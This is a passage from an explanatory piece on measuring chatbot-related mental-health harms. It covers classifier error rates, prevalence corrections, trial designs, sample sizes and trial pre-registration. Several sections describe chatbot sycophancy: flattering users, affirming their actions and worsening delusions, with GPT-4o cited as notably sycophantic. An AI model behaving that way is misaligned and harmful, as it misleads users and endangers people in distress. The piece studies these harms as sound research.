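Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the automated ratings are at least as reliable as those of another clinician. That conclusion is fair, but matching a clinician is a weak standard when clinicians disagree this much. Two automated judges from different companies agreed much more closely, at 0.91, so the scores are repeatable, although both judges could be making the same mistakes. The automated judge almost perfectly separated conversations chosen as clearly high-risk from those chosen as clearly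 low-risk, so the difficulty is mainly with borderline cases. A company whose headline figure depends on borderline cases should publish examples of what it counted and what it left out.

### False alarms when cases are rare

Clinicians cannot read every conversation, so a company needs a classifier, a program that flags possible cases. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of non-cases it does not flag.

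Suppose that 0.07% of a million users really have signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Users without signs | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| Total | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 1,629 flagged users, or 39%, are real cases. The company would report a prevalence of 0.16%, more than twice the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote that compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, but it doesn't publish its system's sensitivity or specificity.

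False alarms also make changes in prevalence look smaller than they are. If the true prevalence halved to 0.035%, the classifier would flag 315 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. The published figure would fall from 0.16% to 0.13%, a drop of only about a fifth.

A classifier that checks each message separately is also more likely to falsely flag users who send more messages. If it has 99.9% specificity per message and its errors are independent, a healthy user who sends 50 messages a week has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm that week, and one who sends 500 has a 39% chance. Heavy users would then appear distressed much more often than light users even if both groups were equally well, and researchers could easily mistake this for an effect of dose.

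If the company knows its error rates, it can correct the estimate. The flagged share is made up of the real cases that the classifier detects plus the false alarms. Rearranging that sum gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

True prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00163 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), which gives back 0.0007, or 0.07%.

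Very small changes in specificity greatly change the estimated prevalence. If the same 0.163% of users were flagged but the specificity were 99.95%, the true prevalence would be 0.13%. If it were 99.85%, the prevalence would be 0.014%, nine times lower. At 99.8%, the formula gives a negative prevalence. To know the false alarm rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point, the company would have to check about 380,000 users who have no signs.

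It is much cheaper to check the users whom the classifier flagged. If clinicians review 1,000 of them at random and confirm 387, then about 39% of flags are correct, and:

True prevalence = flagged share × share of flags that are correct ÷ sensitivity

This is 0.163% × 0.387 ÷ 0.9, or 0.07% again. Chance variation in the clinicians' sample would give a range of only about 0.065% to 0.076%.

The sensitivity is harder to measure, because the 70 missed cases are scattered among almost a million unflagged users. Reviewers could check mainly users who scored just below the classifier's threshold, plus a random sample of the rest, and weight the results to match the whole population. The company would also have to repeat the checks whenever its user population changed. If the true prevalence rose tenfold to 0.7%, the same classifier would be correct for 86% of the users it flagged, instead of 39%.

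To let outsiders make these corrections, a company should publish:

- the case definition and the share of users flagged, before any correction;
- how many flagged and unflagged users people reviewed, how it chose them, and how many were real cases;
- the sensitivity and specificity per user, with confidence intervals;
- how often the reviewers agreed with each other.

None of this would reveal anyone's conversations. It would take clinicians' time, and OpenAI's staff may already have too much to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. But reviewing a random sample of a few thousand users is a much smaller job than responding to everyone in danger.

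### Linking chats to health records

Even a perfect classifier would count only what appears in conversations. To count injuries, researchers would have to find out which users later went to hospital. Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases, invite patients to donate their transcripts and, ideally, link the transcripts to records of admissions, self-harm and changes in medication. They argue this would move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes".

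There are serious objections to linking chats to medical records. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and one member of OpenAI's review team felt she was reading people's diaries. Some users might stop asking for help if they thought this could happen to their chats. Removing names from a transcript may not hide who wrote it, because people describe their jobs, families and exes. Those relatives and exes have not agreed to take part. If a company learned which of its users had been in hospital, it could misuse that information, or a court could demand it.

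Most of these risks come from sharing the text of the chats, which researchers don't need if they are only counting injuries. The company could give an independent research centre a coded list with each person's amount of use, model versions and any flags. A hospital system could supply admissions under the same codes. The centre would match the two lists and publish only totals, so the company would never see the health records and the hospitals would never see the chats. Morrin and colleagues recommend similar safeguards, including separate storage of identifying details and strict limits on access. Even without the text, a leak could still expose who had been in a psychiatric ward.

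Consent is more difficult. Someone having a psychotic episode may not be able to give it, and someone who has died by suicide can't. Brooks let Adler read his transcript after he had recovered, but a study that included only people like him would miss the worst outcomes. It would be better to ask users while they are well, before any harm has happened, and let them withdraw at any time. Teenagers would also need a parent's permission in many places, and those with the most to hide from their parents might be the least likely to take part.

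People who agree to have their records linked will differ from those who refuse. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 116 of the 442 paid volunteers who answered the follow-up survey declined to share even how much they used ChatGPT. If people in distress are more likely to refuse, a linked study will underestimate how common injuries are. The company could partly check this by publishing how often its classifier flags people who agreed and people who refused, without linking the records of anyone who refused.

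A study like this wouldn't need every user. In the earlier invented example, 50,000 people in each group were enough to detect the extra crises. Recruiting that many volunteers seems realistic for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and much easier to justify than linking every user's records without consent.

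## Estimating what would have happened without the AI

In the running example, chatbot users had 60 crises per 10,000 people and the comparison group had 40, so the chatbot seems to have caused 20 extra crises per 10,000 users. That is correct only if the users would also have had 40 without the chatbot. If they were in worse shape to begin with and would have had 55, the chatbot caused only 5. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the chatbot, known as the *counterfactual*, so they have to find a comparison group that gives a good estimate of it.

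### What people would do instead

Researchers also have to decide what the comparison group should be doing. Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial* that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what the person would have done otherwise.

Tappin's main example is a study in *Science* of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users and agree with them. Participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to think afterwards that they had been in the right, and less likely to think they should apologise. The researchers also found that commercial chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and concluded that sycophancy is harmful.

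Tappin replies that the experiments show harm only in comparison with a less flattering chatbot. In one experiment, the researchers told that chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and immoral. Without any chatbot, many people would take the argument to a spouse or a friend, who might side with them even more readily. The 49% figure doesn't show whether they would, because the humans in that comparison were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists.

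This is a good objection to using the study as evidence that chatbots make people worse at handling conflict. But a company training its next model has to choose between a more and a less sycophantic chatbot, and the *Science* study made the right comparison for that decision. Tappin agrees that no counterfactual is correct for every purpose. A chatbot could also be better than the usual alternative and still do damage that its maker could easily prevent. In a similar reply to the essay, one reader welcomed the comparison with real alternatives but also asked for audit trails and escalation to humans.

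The estimated effect of an AI system depends on what people would have done without it. In a loneliness experiment that Tappin describes, people who talked to GPT-3 for 15 minutes became less lonely, by about as much as people who talked to an anonymous stranger online. People who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts did not. Talking to GPT-3 therefore appears to help if people would otherwise have watched YouTube, but to make little difference if they would otherwise have talked to a stranger.

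A longer trial was less favourable to AI. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes how psychologists at the University of British Columbia and elsewhere assigned nearly 300 new students to one of three activities for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with an AI companion designed to be as supportive as possible, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became measurably less lonely. The relief people feel just after talking to a chatbot may not last.

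### Doing nothing as the alternative

In medicine, the same AI system can look dangerous or helpful depending on what it is compared with. *First, do NOHARM* uses 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variations on them. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, by how much good or harm each would do. Following an AI system's recommendations exactly could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

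A journalist could accurately report that the worst system's advice might seriously harm one patient in four, while a company could accurately report that following the same advice is safer than doing nothing, with one fewer potentially severe harm for every 8 cases. Compared with the best system, the worst has one more potentially severe harm for about every 5 cases.

Doing nothing scores badly partly because a doctor had already decided that each of these patients needed a specialist's opinion. Leaving out a necessary step counts as harm, and such omissions also made up more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors. For someone asking a chatbot about a mild cold, doing nothing might be the safest option.

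Without AI, most of these patients would have had a doctor's plan, so doctors are a fairer comparator. The researchers asked 101 generalist physicians to write plans for six cases each, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any resource they liked. This is a *crossover* design, in which each person serves as their own comparison. The physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still below many of the AI systems working alone. Those scores combine how correct and how complete a plan was, so you can't subtract them from the 37%. You could calculate a risk difference between AI and doctors only if the researchers published the share of the physicians' plans that could cause severe harm.

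### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Random assignment gives the most trustworthy comparison group, because only chance decides who joins it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also randomly assigned whether the topics were personal, non-personal or up to the participant, which made nine combinations.

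The differences between these set-ups were small. In a statistical model of loneliness at the end of the trial, people who used the neutral and engaging voices were slightly less lonely than those who used text (coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03). People assigned to personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (0.03), but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.06).

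These estimates hold daily time with the chatbot constant, which is questionable because the type of chatbot affected that time. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes with text. If the engaging voice made people lonelier by keeping them talking, holding time constant would remove that part of its effect from the estimate.

Fang and colleagues also found that participants who spent more time using ChatGPT were lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it at the end of the trial. But participants chose how much to use it, from about 1 to 28 minutes a day, so this result is observational even though it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. That would not account for someone whose partner moved out in week two and who then felt lonelier and chatted more as a result.

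On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because nobody in the trial went without a chatbot. The trial can therefore give a risk difference between two versions of ChatGPT, but not between using ChatGPT and not using it.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish. Students became less lonely over a semester whether or not they had the app, although those who had it improved faster. Without the control group, the researchers could only have compared students before and after using the app, and would have mistakenly credited it with the whole improvement.

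### Trials in which some people go without

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to spend three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the results for the 183 participants. The trial found no overall effect of the chatbot on loneliness, social health or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. But with about 90 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so this one could easily have missed a smaller harm or benefit.

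Zhao and colleagues found that people who gave up AI for two weeks were less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.10 standard deviations during the trial and 0.16 two weeks after it ended. They also saw others in person more often, and some described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues instead of consulting a chatbot. This supports the idea that AI replaces small everyday contacts. Their emotional state and general wellbeing did not detectably change.

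The result is useful but rather fragile. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the size of the one they found. They recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so those who relied on it most may have stayed out. Of the two-week participants who reached the final survey, 81% had fully complied. The trial also estimates the effect of taking AI away, which may differ from the effect of introducing it.

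None of this produces a number needed to harm, because the researchers compared average scores, not the share of people who had some event. You can make a rough conversion by supposing that loneliness scores follow a bell curve and that researchers call the top 10% "severely lonely". If giving up AI moves the whole curve down by 0.10 standard deviations, that share falls to about 8.4%, a risk difference of 1.6 percentage points. This assumes the effect is the same for everyone, but it might be large for a few people and zero for the rest. It would be better for researchers to choose a cut-off in advance and publish the share of each group above it.

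Trials lasting a few weeks can also miss harms that develop slowly. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that someone who sees less of other people may not feel lonely at first, but may gradually become worse at connecting with them.

### Staged rollouts and A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives users one of two versions of a product and compares the outcomes. For example, an AI company could switch off a chatbot's memory for a random 1% of users for a year, then compare how often the two groups show signs of crisis. Like the MIT and OpenAI trial, this would measure the effect of a feature rather than the chatbot as a whole.

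To study the whole product, a company could offer free subscriptions to a random half of a large group of people. Suppose the offer raises the share who use the chatbot from 30% to 50%, and the half that received it has 2 more crises per 10,000 people. Only 20% of people changed their behaviour because of the offer, so the effect on them is 2 ÷ 0.2, or 10 extra crises per 10,000. This assumes that the offer affects crises only by getting people to use the chatbot. The drawback is that the trial needs about 25 times as many participants as one in which everybody does as assigned, because only a fifth of people respond to the offer.

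Companies also often launch a product in one place before another. Suppose a chatbot reaches one country in March and a similar neighbour in September. Over the summer, crises rise from 40 to 55 per 10,000 people in the first country and from 42 to 47 in the second. The increase is 10 per 10,000 larger in the first country, and researchers could attribute that difference to the chatbot if the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This method is called *difference in differences*. The estimate would be wrong if a recession in one country also changed its crisis rate.

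A company could make the comparison more reliable by launching in many regions in a random order, a design known as a *stepped-wedge* trial. Every region eventually gets the product, and because researchers count crises across the whole population, they also detect harm to people who never use it. But the comparison group disappears once the last region has the product, so the method is better suited to harms that appear within weeks than to harms that take years to appear.

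### Why people in distress seek out chatbots

Most research on chatbots and mental health has no random assignment. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles, of which 32 are general articles without new data and only seven focus on psychosis or delusions. Many of the others report correlations, for instance between dependence on chatbots and symptoms of poor mental health. The review also cites surveys in which 24% to 48.7% of users turned to AI for help with their mental health, so many users may already have been in distress.

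Suppose that 200 people out of 10,000 are heading for a crisis this month and have started to lie awake at night. Half of them begin talking to a chatbot every night, as do 10% of the other 9,800. That makes 1,080 nightly users, of whom 100, or 9.3%, have a crisis. Among the remaining 8,920 people, 100, or 1.1%, have a crisis. The risk looks eight times as high among nightly users, although the chatbot had no effect. If it had prevented 20 of their crises, the risk would still look more than six times as high.

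Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring people's distress before they start using a chatbot and counting only crises that begin afterwards. They can also compare people who turn to a chatbot for support with people who turn to a helpline or a meditation app, since both groups were looking for help. Another check is to measure an outcome that a chatbot can't plausibly affect, such as appendicitis. If appendicitis is also more common among chatbot users, the two groups probably differ in some way that the researchers didn't measure.

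Following people over time helps to show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, an article on an app maker's website, Moen (2026) summarises a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and lonelier people also went on to use chatbots more.

Long studies tend to lose participants, however. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and found that companionship use predicted lower wellbeing. Only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey about a year later. The study adjusted for this with a model of who was likely to return, but no model can fully make up for 743 missing people. If, for example, 20% of those who returned had got worse, the share among everyone who started could be anything from 7%,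 if none of the missing people got worse, to 70%, if all of them did.

### Health records and background rates

Hospital records cover everyone who was treated, including people who would not answer a survey, but clinicians may not ask about AI.

Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that they found 181 relevant notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients, or about 7 in 10,000 of those searched, mostly by worsening delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Far more than 126 patients almost certainly used chatbots, so most use was never recorded in the notes. One of the researchers, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, told Neuroscience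 News that they were seeing only "the tip of the iceberg", but he also said the study does not prove that chatbots caused the harm. Some patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms.

Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States. Among 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, 28 had psychosis that the researchers linked to chatbot use, or 1.3 in 10,000. Another 28 had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used it. Attributing every delusion about AI to chatbot use would therefore have doubled the count. In 64% of the linked cases, the chatbot seemed to have worsened existing symptoms, and it rarely seemed to have triggered new ones.

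The Danish rate is about five times the American rate, but the Danish researchers counted several kinds of harm, while the American researchers counted only psychosis. Neither rate is a risk difference, because both groups divided by the number of psychiatric patients, not chatbot users, and counted only cases linked to a chatbot.

The Vanderbilt researchers also noted that 24 of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. About 23 of the study's 40 months fell after that date, so if cases had been spread evenly, about 16 would have appeared after it. The excess could be due to GPT-4o, but during the same period many more people started using chatbots and more clinicians learned to ask about them.

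A better use of records is to count all new cases of psychosis among chatbot users, whatever their apparent cause, and compare the total with the background rate:

Expected cases = number of users × years of follow-up × yearly background rate

Suppose five million people start using a chatbot, and 30 in every 100,000 people of their age develop psychosis each year. In the first four weeks, you would expect 5,000,000 × 4/52 × 0.0003, or about 115 cases. If hospitals record 150, the chatbot could have caused the extra 35. But if the people who signed up already had a yearly risk of 39 in 100,000, perhaps because more of them were isolated or used drugs, you would expect 150 cases even without the chatbot.

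A comparison with background rates is therefore best used as a quick check on whether chance could plausibly explain an alarming number of reports. It works poorly for small effects but well for large ones, because a tenfold excess would be hard to explain by the kind of people who signed up. It also cannot show which cases the chatbot caused. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting causes of a patient's decline, but not the main one.

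### How many people a trial would need

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two risks at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. In the running example, p₁ is 0.006 and p₀ is 0.004, which gives 7.84 × 0.009948 ÷ 0.000004, or about 19,500 people per group. You would expect 117 crises among those who used the chatbot and 78 among those who didn't.

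| Risk over six months without the chatbot | Risk with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (as for users with severe depression) | 6% | 1,900 |
| 0.4% | 0.6% | 19,500 |
| 0.4% | 0.5% | 70,000 |
| 0.04% | 0.06% | 196,000 |
| 0.007% (a very rare harm, such as suicide) | 0.0105% | 1.1 million |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people a trial needs, and making the harm ten times rarer multiplies that number by about ten. Dropouts and people who never use the chatbot increase it further. If 20% of participants drop out, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial, researchers must recruit about 24,400 per group. If a fifth of those assigned to use the chatbot never open it, the difference shrinks to 16 crises per 10,000, and the trial needs about 29,000 per group before allowing for dropouts.

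Existing trials are much smaller. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), one of the larger ones, recruited 2,028 people in the UK for a month-long study. If Fang and colleagues had split their 981 participants into users and non-users and followed them for six months, they could have expected about three crises in one group and two in the other. Trials of this size can measure loneliness, which everyone feels to some degree, but they are almost useless for measuring suicide attempts or psychosis.

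Recruiting people with severe depression would cut the number of participants needed by about 90%, but a harmful chatbot would also be most likely to hurt these people.

### Randomising people to a suspected harm

Doctors usually justify random assignment by arguing that nobody yet knows which option is better. That was reasonable for the Kenyan clinics, where AI Consult might have prevented errors or caused them. That argument would not justify assigning people with a history of psychosis to a model known to reinforce delusions.

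Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by randomly assigning people to less of the suspected harm. Zhao and colleagues did this by paying existing users to stop. A company could do it by giving a new safeguard to half of its users, provided it doesn't have good evidence that the safeguard works. Stopping can also hurt people. Someone who talks to ChatGPT to get through suicidal thoughts at night might be worse off without it. A trial should therefore let participants start again whenever they want, check on them regularly, and have an independent committee that can see the results early and end the trial.

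Excluding everyone at high risk is the simplest way to protect them. But if a trial found a chatbot harmless to people with no history of mental illness, we would still know little about its effects on the users who most worry psychiatrists.

Not running trials also carries a risk. A company that releases an untested feature to hundreds of millions of people exposes all of them to any harm it causes, and without a comparison group the company may never detect that harm. I think this is a strong argument for testing new features on random samples before a full launch, but it doesn't excuse testing people without their knowledge. When a trial measures outcomes as serious as mental health crises, the company should ask users to take part and have outsiders review the plan.

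### What blinding can mean for a chatbot

In a drug trial, a placebo keeps patients from knowing which group they are in, so their expectations can't favour either one. A chatbot has no equivalent, because people know whether they are using it. This matters most when participants report their own feelings, since someone paid $80 to live without AI for two weeks can probably guess what the researchers hope to find.

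Zhao and colleagues tried to limit this by having the comparison group give up AI too, for one day, so that everyone went without it at some point. Other comparison groups can make the problem worse. In a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, the comparison group knew they were on a waiting list for it. Tappin notes that being on a waiting list may itself worsen symptoms, which would make Therabot look more effective than it is.

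Blinding is easier when everyone gets a chatbot and only the version differs. A company could vary how warm or agreeable a model is without telling participants which version they have, although some would guess. Researchers can also hide group assignments from whoever judges the outcome, as Korom and colleagues did with the physicians who rated Penda's records. They can also choose outcomes that depend less on expectations. A person who expects to feel better without AI may well report less loneliness on a questionnaire, but that expectation is much less likely to affect whether they are hospitalized.

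## Registering studies before the results are known

Even researchers who measure the right outcomes can choose which ones to report after seeing the results. Suppose a company tests a safeguard that has no effect and measures 20 unrelated outcomes. There is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement, and the company could publish only that one. Pre-registration makes this easier to detect, because anyone can compare the published outcomes with a dated plan.

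### What a trial registration contains

The World Health Organization (WHO) lists 24 items that a full registration must include. Some identify the trial, its funders and the person responsible for it. Others describe who can take part, what each group will receive and how many people the researchers plan to enrol.

The most useful item in a registration for checking a paper later is the primary outcome, the main result by which the researchers will judge the treatment. They must name it and state how and when they will measure it. WHO's example is depression, measured by the Beck Depression Score, 18 weeks after treatment ends. Without the time point, researchers could measure depression at 6, 12 and 18 weeks and report whichever result looked best. Secondary outcomes need the same details. After the trial, the researchers add their results, including adverse events.

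The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends in its policy, *L. Clinical Trials*, that journals consider a trial only if the researchers registered it by the time the first participant consented. Since April 2026, British rules have also required researchers to register a trial before the first participant joins or within 90 days of approval, whichever is sooner, according to Citeline, a pharmaceutical data company.

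ICMJE's policy covers studies that assign people to a health-related intervention to see how it affects their health. A trial of a therapy chatbot clearly qualifies. Switching off a chatbot's memory for 1% of users and counting crises is a borderline case, because memory is not meant to treat anything. A weekly count of users in distress does not qualify, because the users are not assigned to an intervention. ICMJE encourages researchers to register such observational studies but does not require them to.

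### Checking a paper against its registration

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. A reader can follow the same steps:

1. Find a protocol (the detailed plan) dated before the trial began. If there isn't one, open the registry entry's history and use the last version from before that date.
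2. List every planned outcome, with its measure and time point.
3. Search the paper and its appendices for each one, and note any that are missing or have moved between primary and secondary.
4. List the outcomes in the paper that were not in the plan.
5. Check whether the authors disclosed the changes. Goldacre and colleagues counted an openly declared change as correct reporting, because there are often good reasons for one.

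Each trial took the team between one and seven hours.

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of 89 articles, describes an eye study whose registered primary outcome was sharpness of vision at six months. The published primary outcome was the number of participants who became short-sighted over three years. The second outcome may well be better, but someone who read only the published study could not know that the researchers had originally chosen another.

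### Does registration change results?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none were registered before publication, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The 25 published later were all registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) found such a benefit. But 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose a primary outcome after seeing the results, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

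All the unregistered trials in this comparison are older than all the registered ones, so something else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less for a new treatment to add, and they do not claim that registration caused the drop. Of the 25 registered trials, 18 received their first funding before the US registry opened in 2000, so many were probably under way before they were registered.

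Other comparisons of registered and unregistered trials have produced conflicting results. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration policy*, 89% of unregistered trials reported favourable findings, compared with 64% of registered ones, although only 35 trials were unregistered. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were just as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones.

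Registration may do more to stop bad results from going unpublished. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* looked at psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after a 2007 US law required companies to register trials and post results. Of the 29 trials before the law that did not clearly favour the drug, researchers left 10 unpublished and published 7 with a misleading interpretation. After the law there were only 6 such trials, and researchers published all of them, one with a misleading interpretation. The change is encouraging, but six is a very small number of trials.

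### Switched outcomes and missing results

Registration also lets readers see when researchers depart from their plans. Of the 67 trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying they were new.

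The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs. Some editors argued that protocols were a more reliable guide than registry entries, but only 29 of the trials had a public protocol from before the trial started. *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes is acceptable if it doesn't affect the main results.

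That last objection is partly valid. The 87% includes trials that left out a minor secondary outcome, whereas only 19% failed to report a planned primary outcome at all. The team chose not to judge whether any discrepancy would mislead doctors. It also made mistakes, although it knows of only two among 756 discrepancies.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, compared the effects reported by 389 registered trials. The 130 trials that had changed a primary outcome reported effects 16% larger on average than the rest. If the typical trial without a change reported a 20% cut in the odds of a bad outcome, the typical trial with a change would report a cut of about 33%. But when Chen and colleagues left out trials with more than two groups, the gap shrank to 4% and was no longer statistically significant.

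Late registration is also still common. *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, by Nelson, Tse and colleagues, examined 100 registered trials published in 2024 and found that 23 had started before they were registered.

Some registered trials never report their results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that sponsors had posted results for 64% of 4,209 trials, and for 41% within the legal deadline of one year. The odds of complying were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-government sponsors. In 2026 the US drug regulator, the FDA, estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results on the registry, and sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000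 a day (RAPS, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*), but according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, it has issued 232 preliminary warnings, eight formal notices and no fines since 2013.

Audits that check only the registry overstate how many trials go unreported, because some of the missing results are in journals. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that researchers had posted results on the registry for only 46% of 1,091 trials, but had reported results somewhere, including on conference posters, for 81% within five years.

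### How an AI company can choose its result

Medical journals could insist on registration because researchers need to publish in them. An AI company can publish its figures on its own website, so the ICMJE's policy has little influence on it. The company also has more ways to produce a favorable figure than most trialists do.

One is the threshold at which an answer counts as harmful. Suppose an automated grader scores 1,000 answers from each of two models on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 10:

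| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers scoring 4 or more | 250 | 160 | 36% fall |
| Answers scoring 7 or more | 50 | 60 | 20% rise |

If the company chose the threshold after seeing these results, it could announce a 36% cut in harmful answers, and nobody outside the company would know that the worst answers had become more common.

The reported result also depends on the test set, the grader and the older model used for comparison. For psychosis and mania, the fall in undesired responses in OpenAI's data ranges from 39% to 89%, depending on the method and the older model. OpenAI published the data from all three of its methods, but another company could have published only the best result. A company could also delay publishing a bad quarter's figures until it had replaced the model, then present them as a past problem.

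A company that can choose among three test sets, two graders, three thresholds, four older models and three dates has 216 comparisons to pick from. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment that tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number that someone has just seen. The versions differed in such things as the model, the instructions and the treatment of extreme answers. Some showed strong human-like anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could select three models that agreed and present them as evidence that the finding was robust.

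Changing a harm taxonomy between reports is similar to switching an outcome in a trial, because a company that narrows its definition can publish a lower rate even if its users' condition hasn't changed. OpenAI warns that later figures may not be comparable, which is better than silence, but readers can't tell from the warning how much of a change comes from the definition.

The comparison with trials has limits, because quarterly reporting has no set end. A company that learns from clinicians that its definition misses real cases should change it. Under the standard that Goldacre and colleagues used, this would be acceptable if the company declared the change and gave its reasons.

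### Which AI studies had registered plans

Several recent studies of chatbot users were registered in advance. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers running the MIT and OpenAI trial registered two questions on the website AsPredicted. They asked whether an engaging voice, or personal topics, would lead to different levels of loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. Fang and colleagues reported all four outcomes, so they did not drop one that turned out badly. But neither question covered how long people spent with ChatGPT, so the finding that heavier users were lonelier is better treated as a hypothesis to test in the next study.

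*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the Replika trial, registered all its hypotheses and analyses on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public research archive. This was especially worthwhile because the final survey covered about a dozen measures, from self-esteem to opinions of AI, and the researchers could otherwise have presented any of them as the main result. Zhao and colleagues also registered their trial of giving up AI.

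A statement that a study was pre-registered doesn't show that the researchers followed the plan. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) is easier to check than most studies because the researchers registered it in April 2025 and later posted a list of what they had changed and when. They used a larger statistical model than planned, which they believe made their analysis more cautious. Because they disclosed the change, readers can judge whether it did.

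Independent checks are rare outside medicine. Of the 89 articles in the review of discrepancies, whose search ran to the end of 2019, all but two were about clinical trials or systematic reviews. There are still few AI user studies, so a team could repeat the *COMPare* exercise on them with fairly little work.

### CHART and other checklists

In many studies of chatbots, researchers put a set of health questions to several chatbots and score the answers, without involving any users. The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) is a reporting checklist for such studies. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, CHART emphasises details such as the exact model, how the researchers developed and sent their questions, the standard they judged answers against, and any potentially harmful replies.

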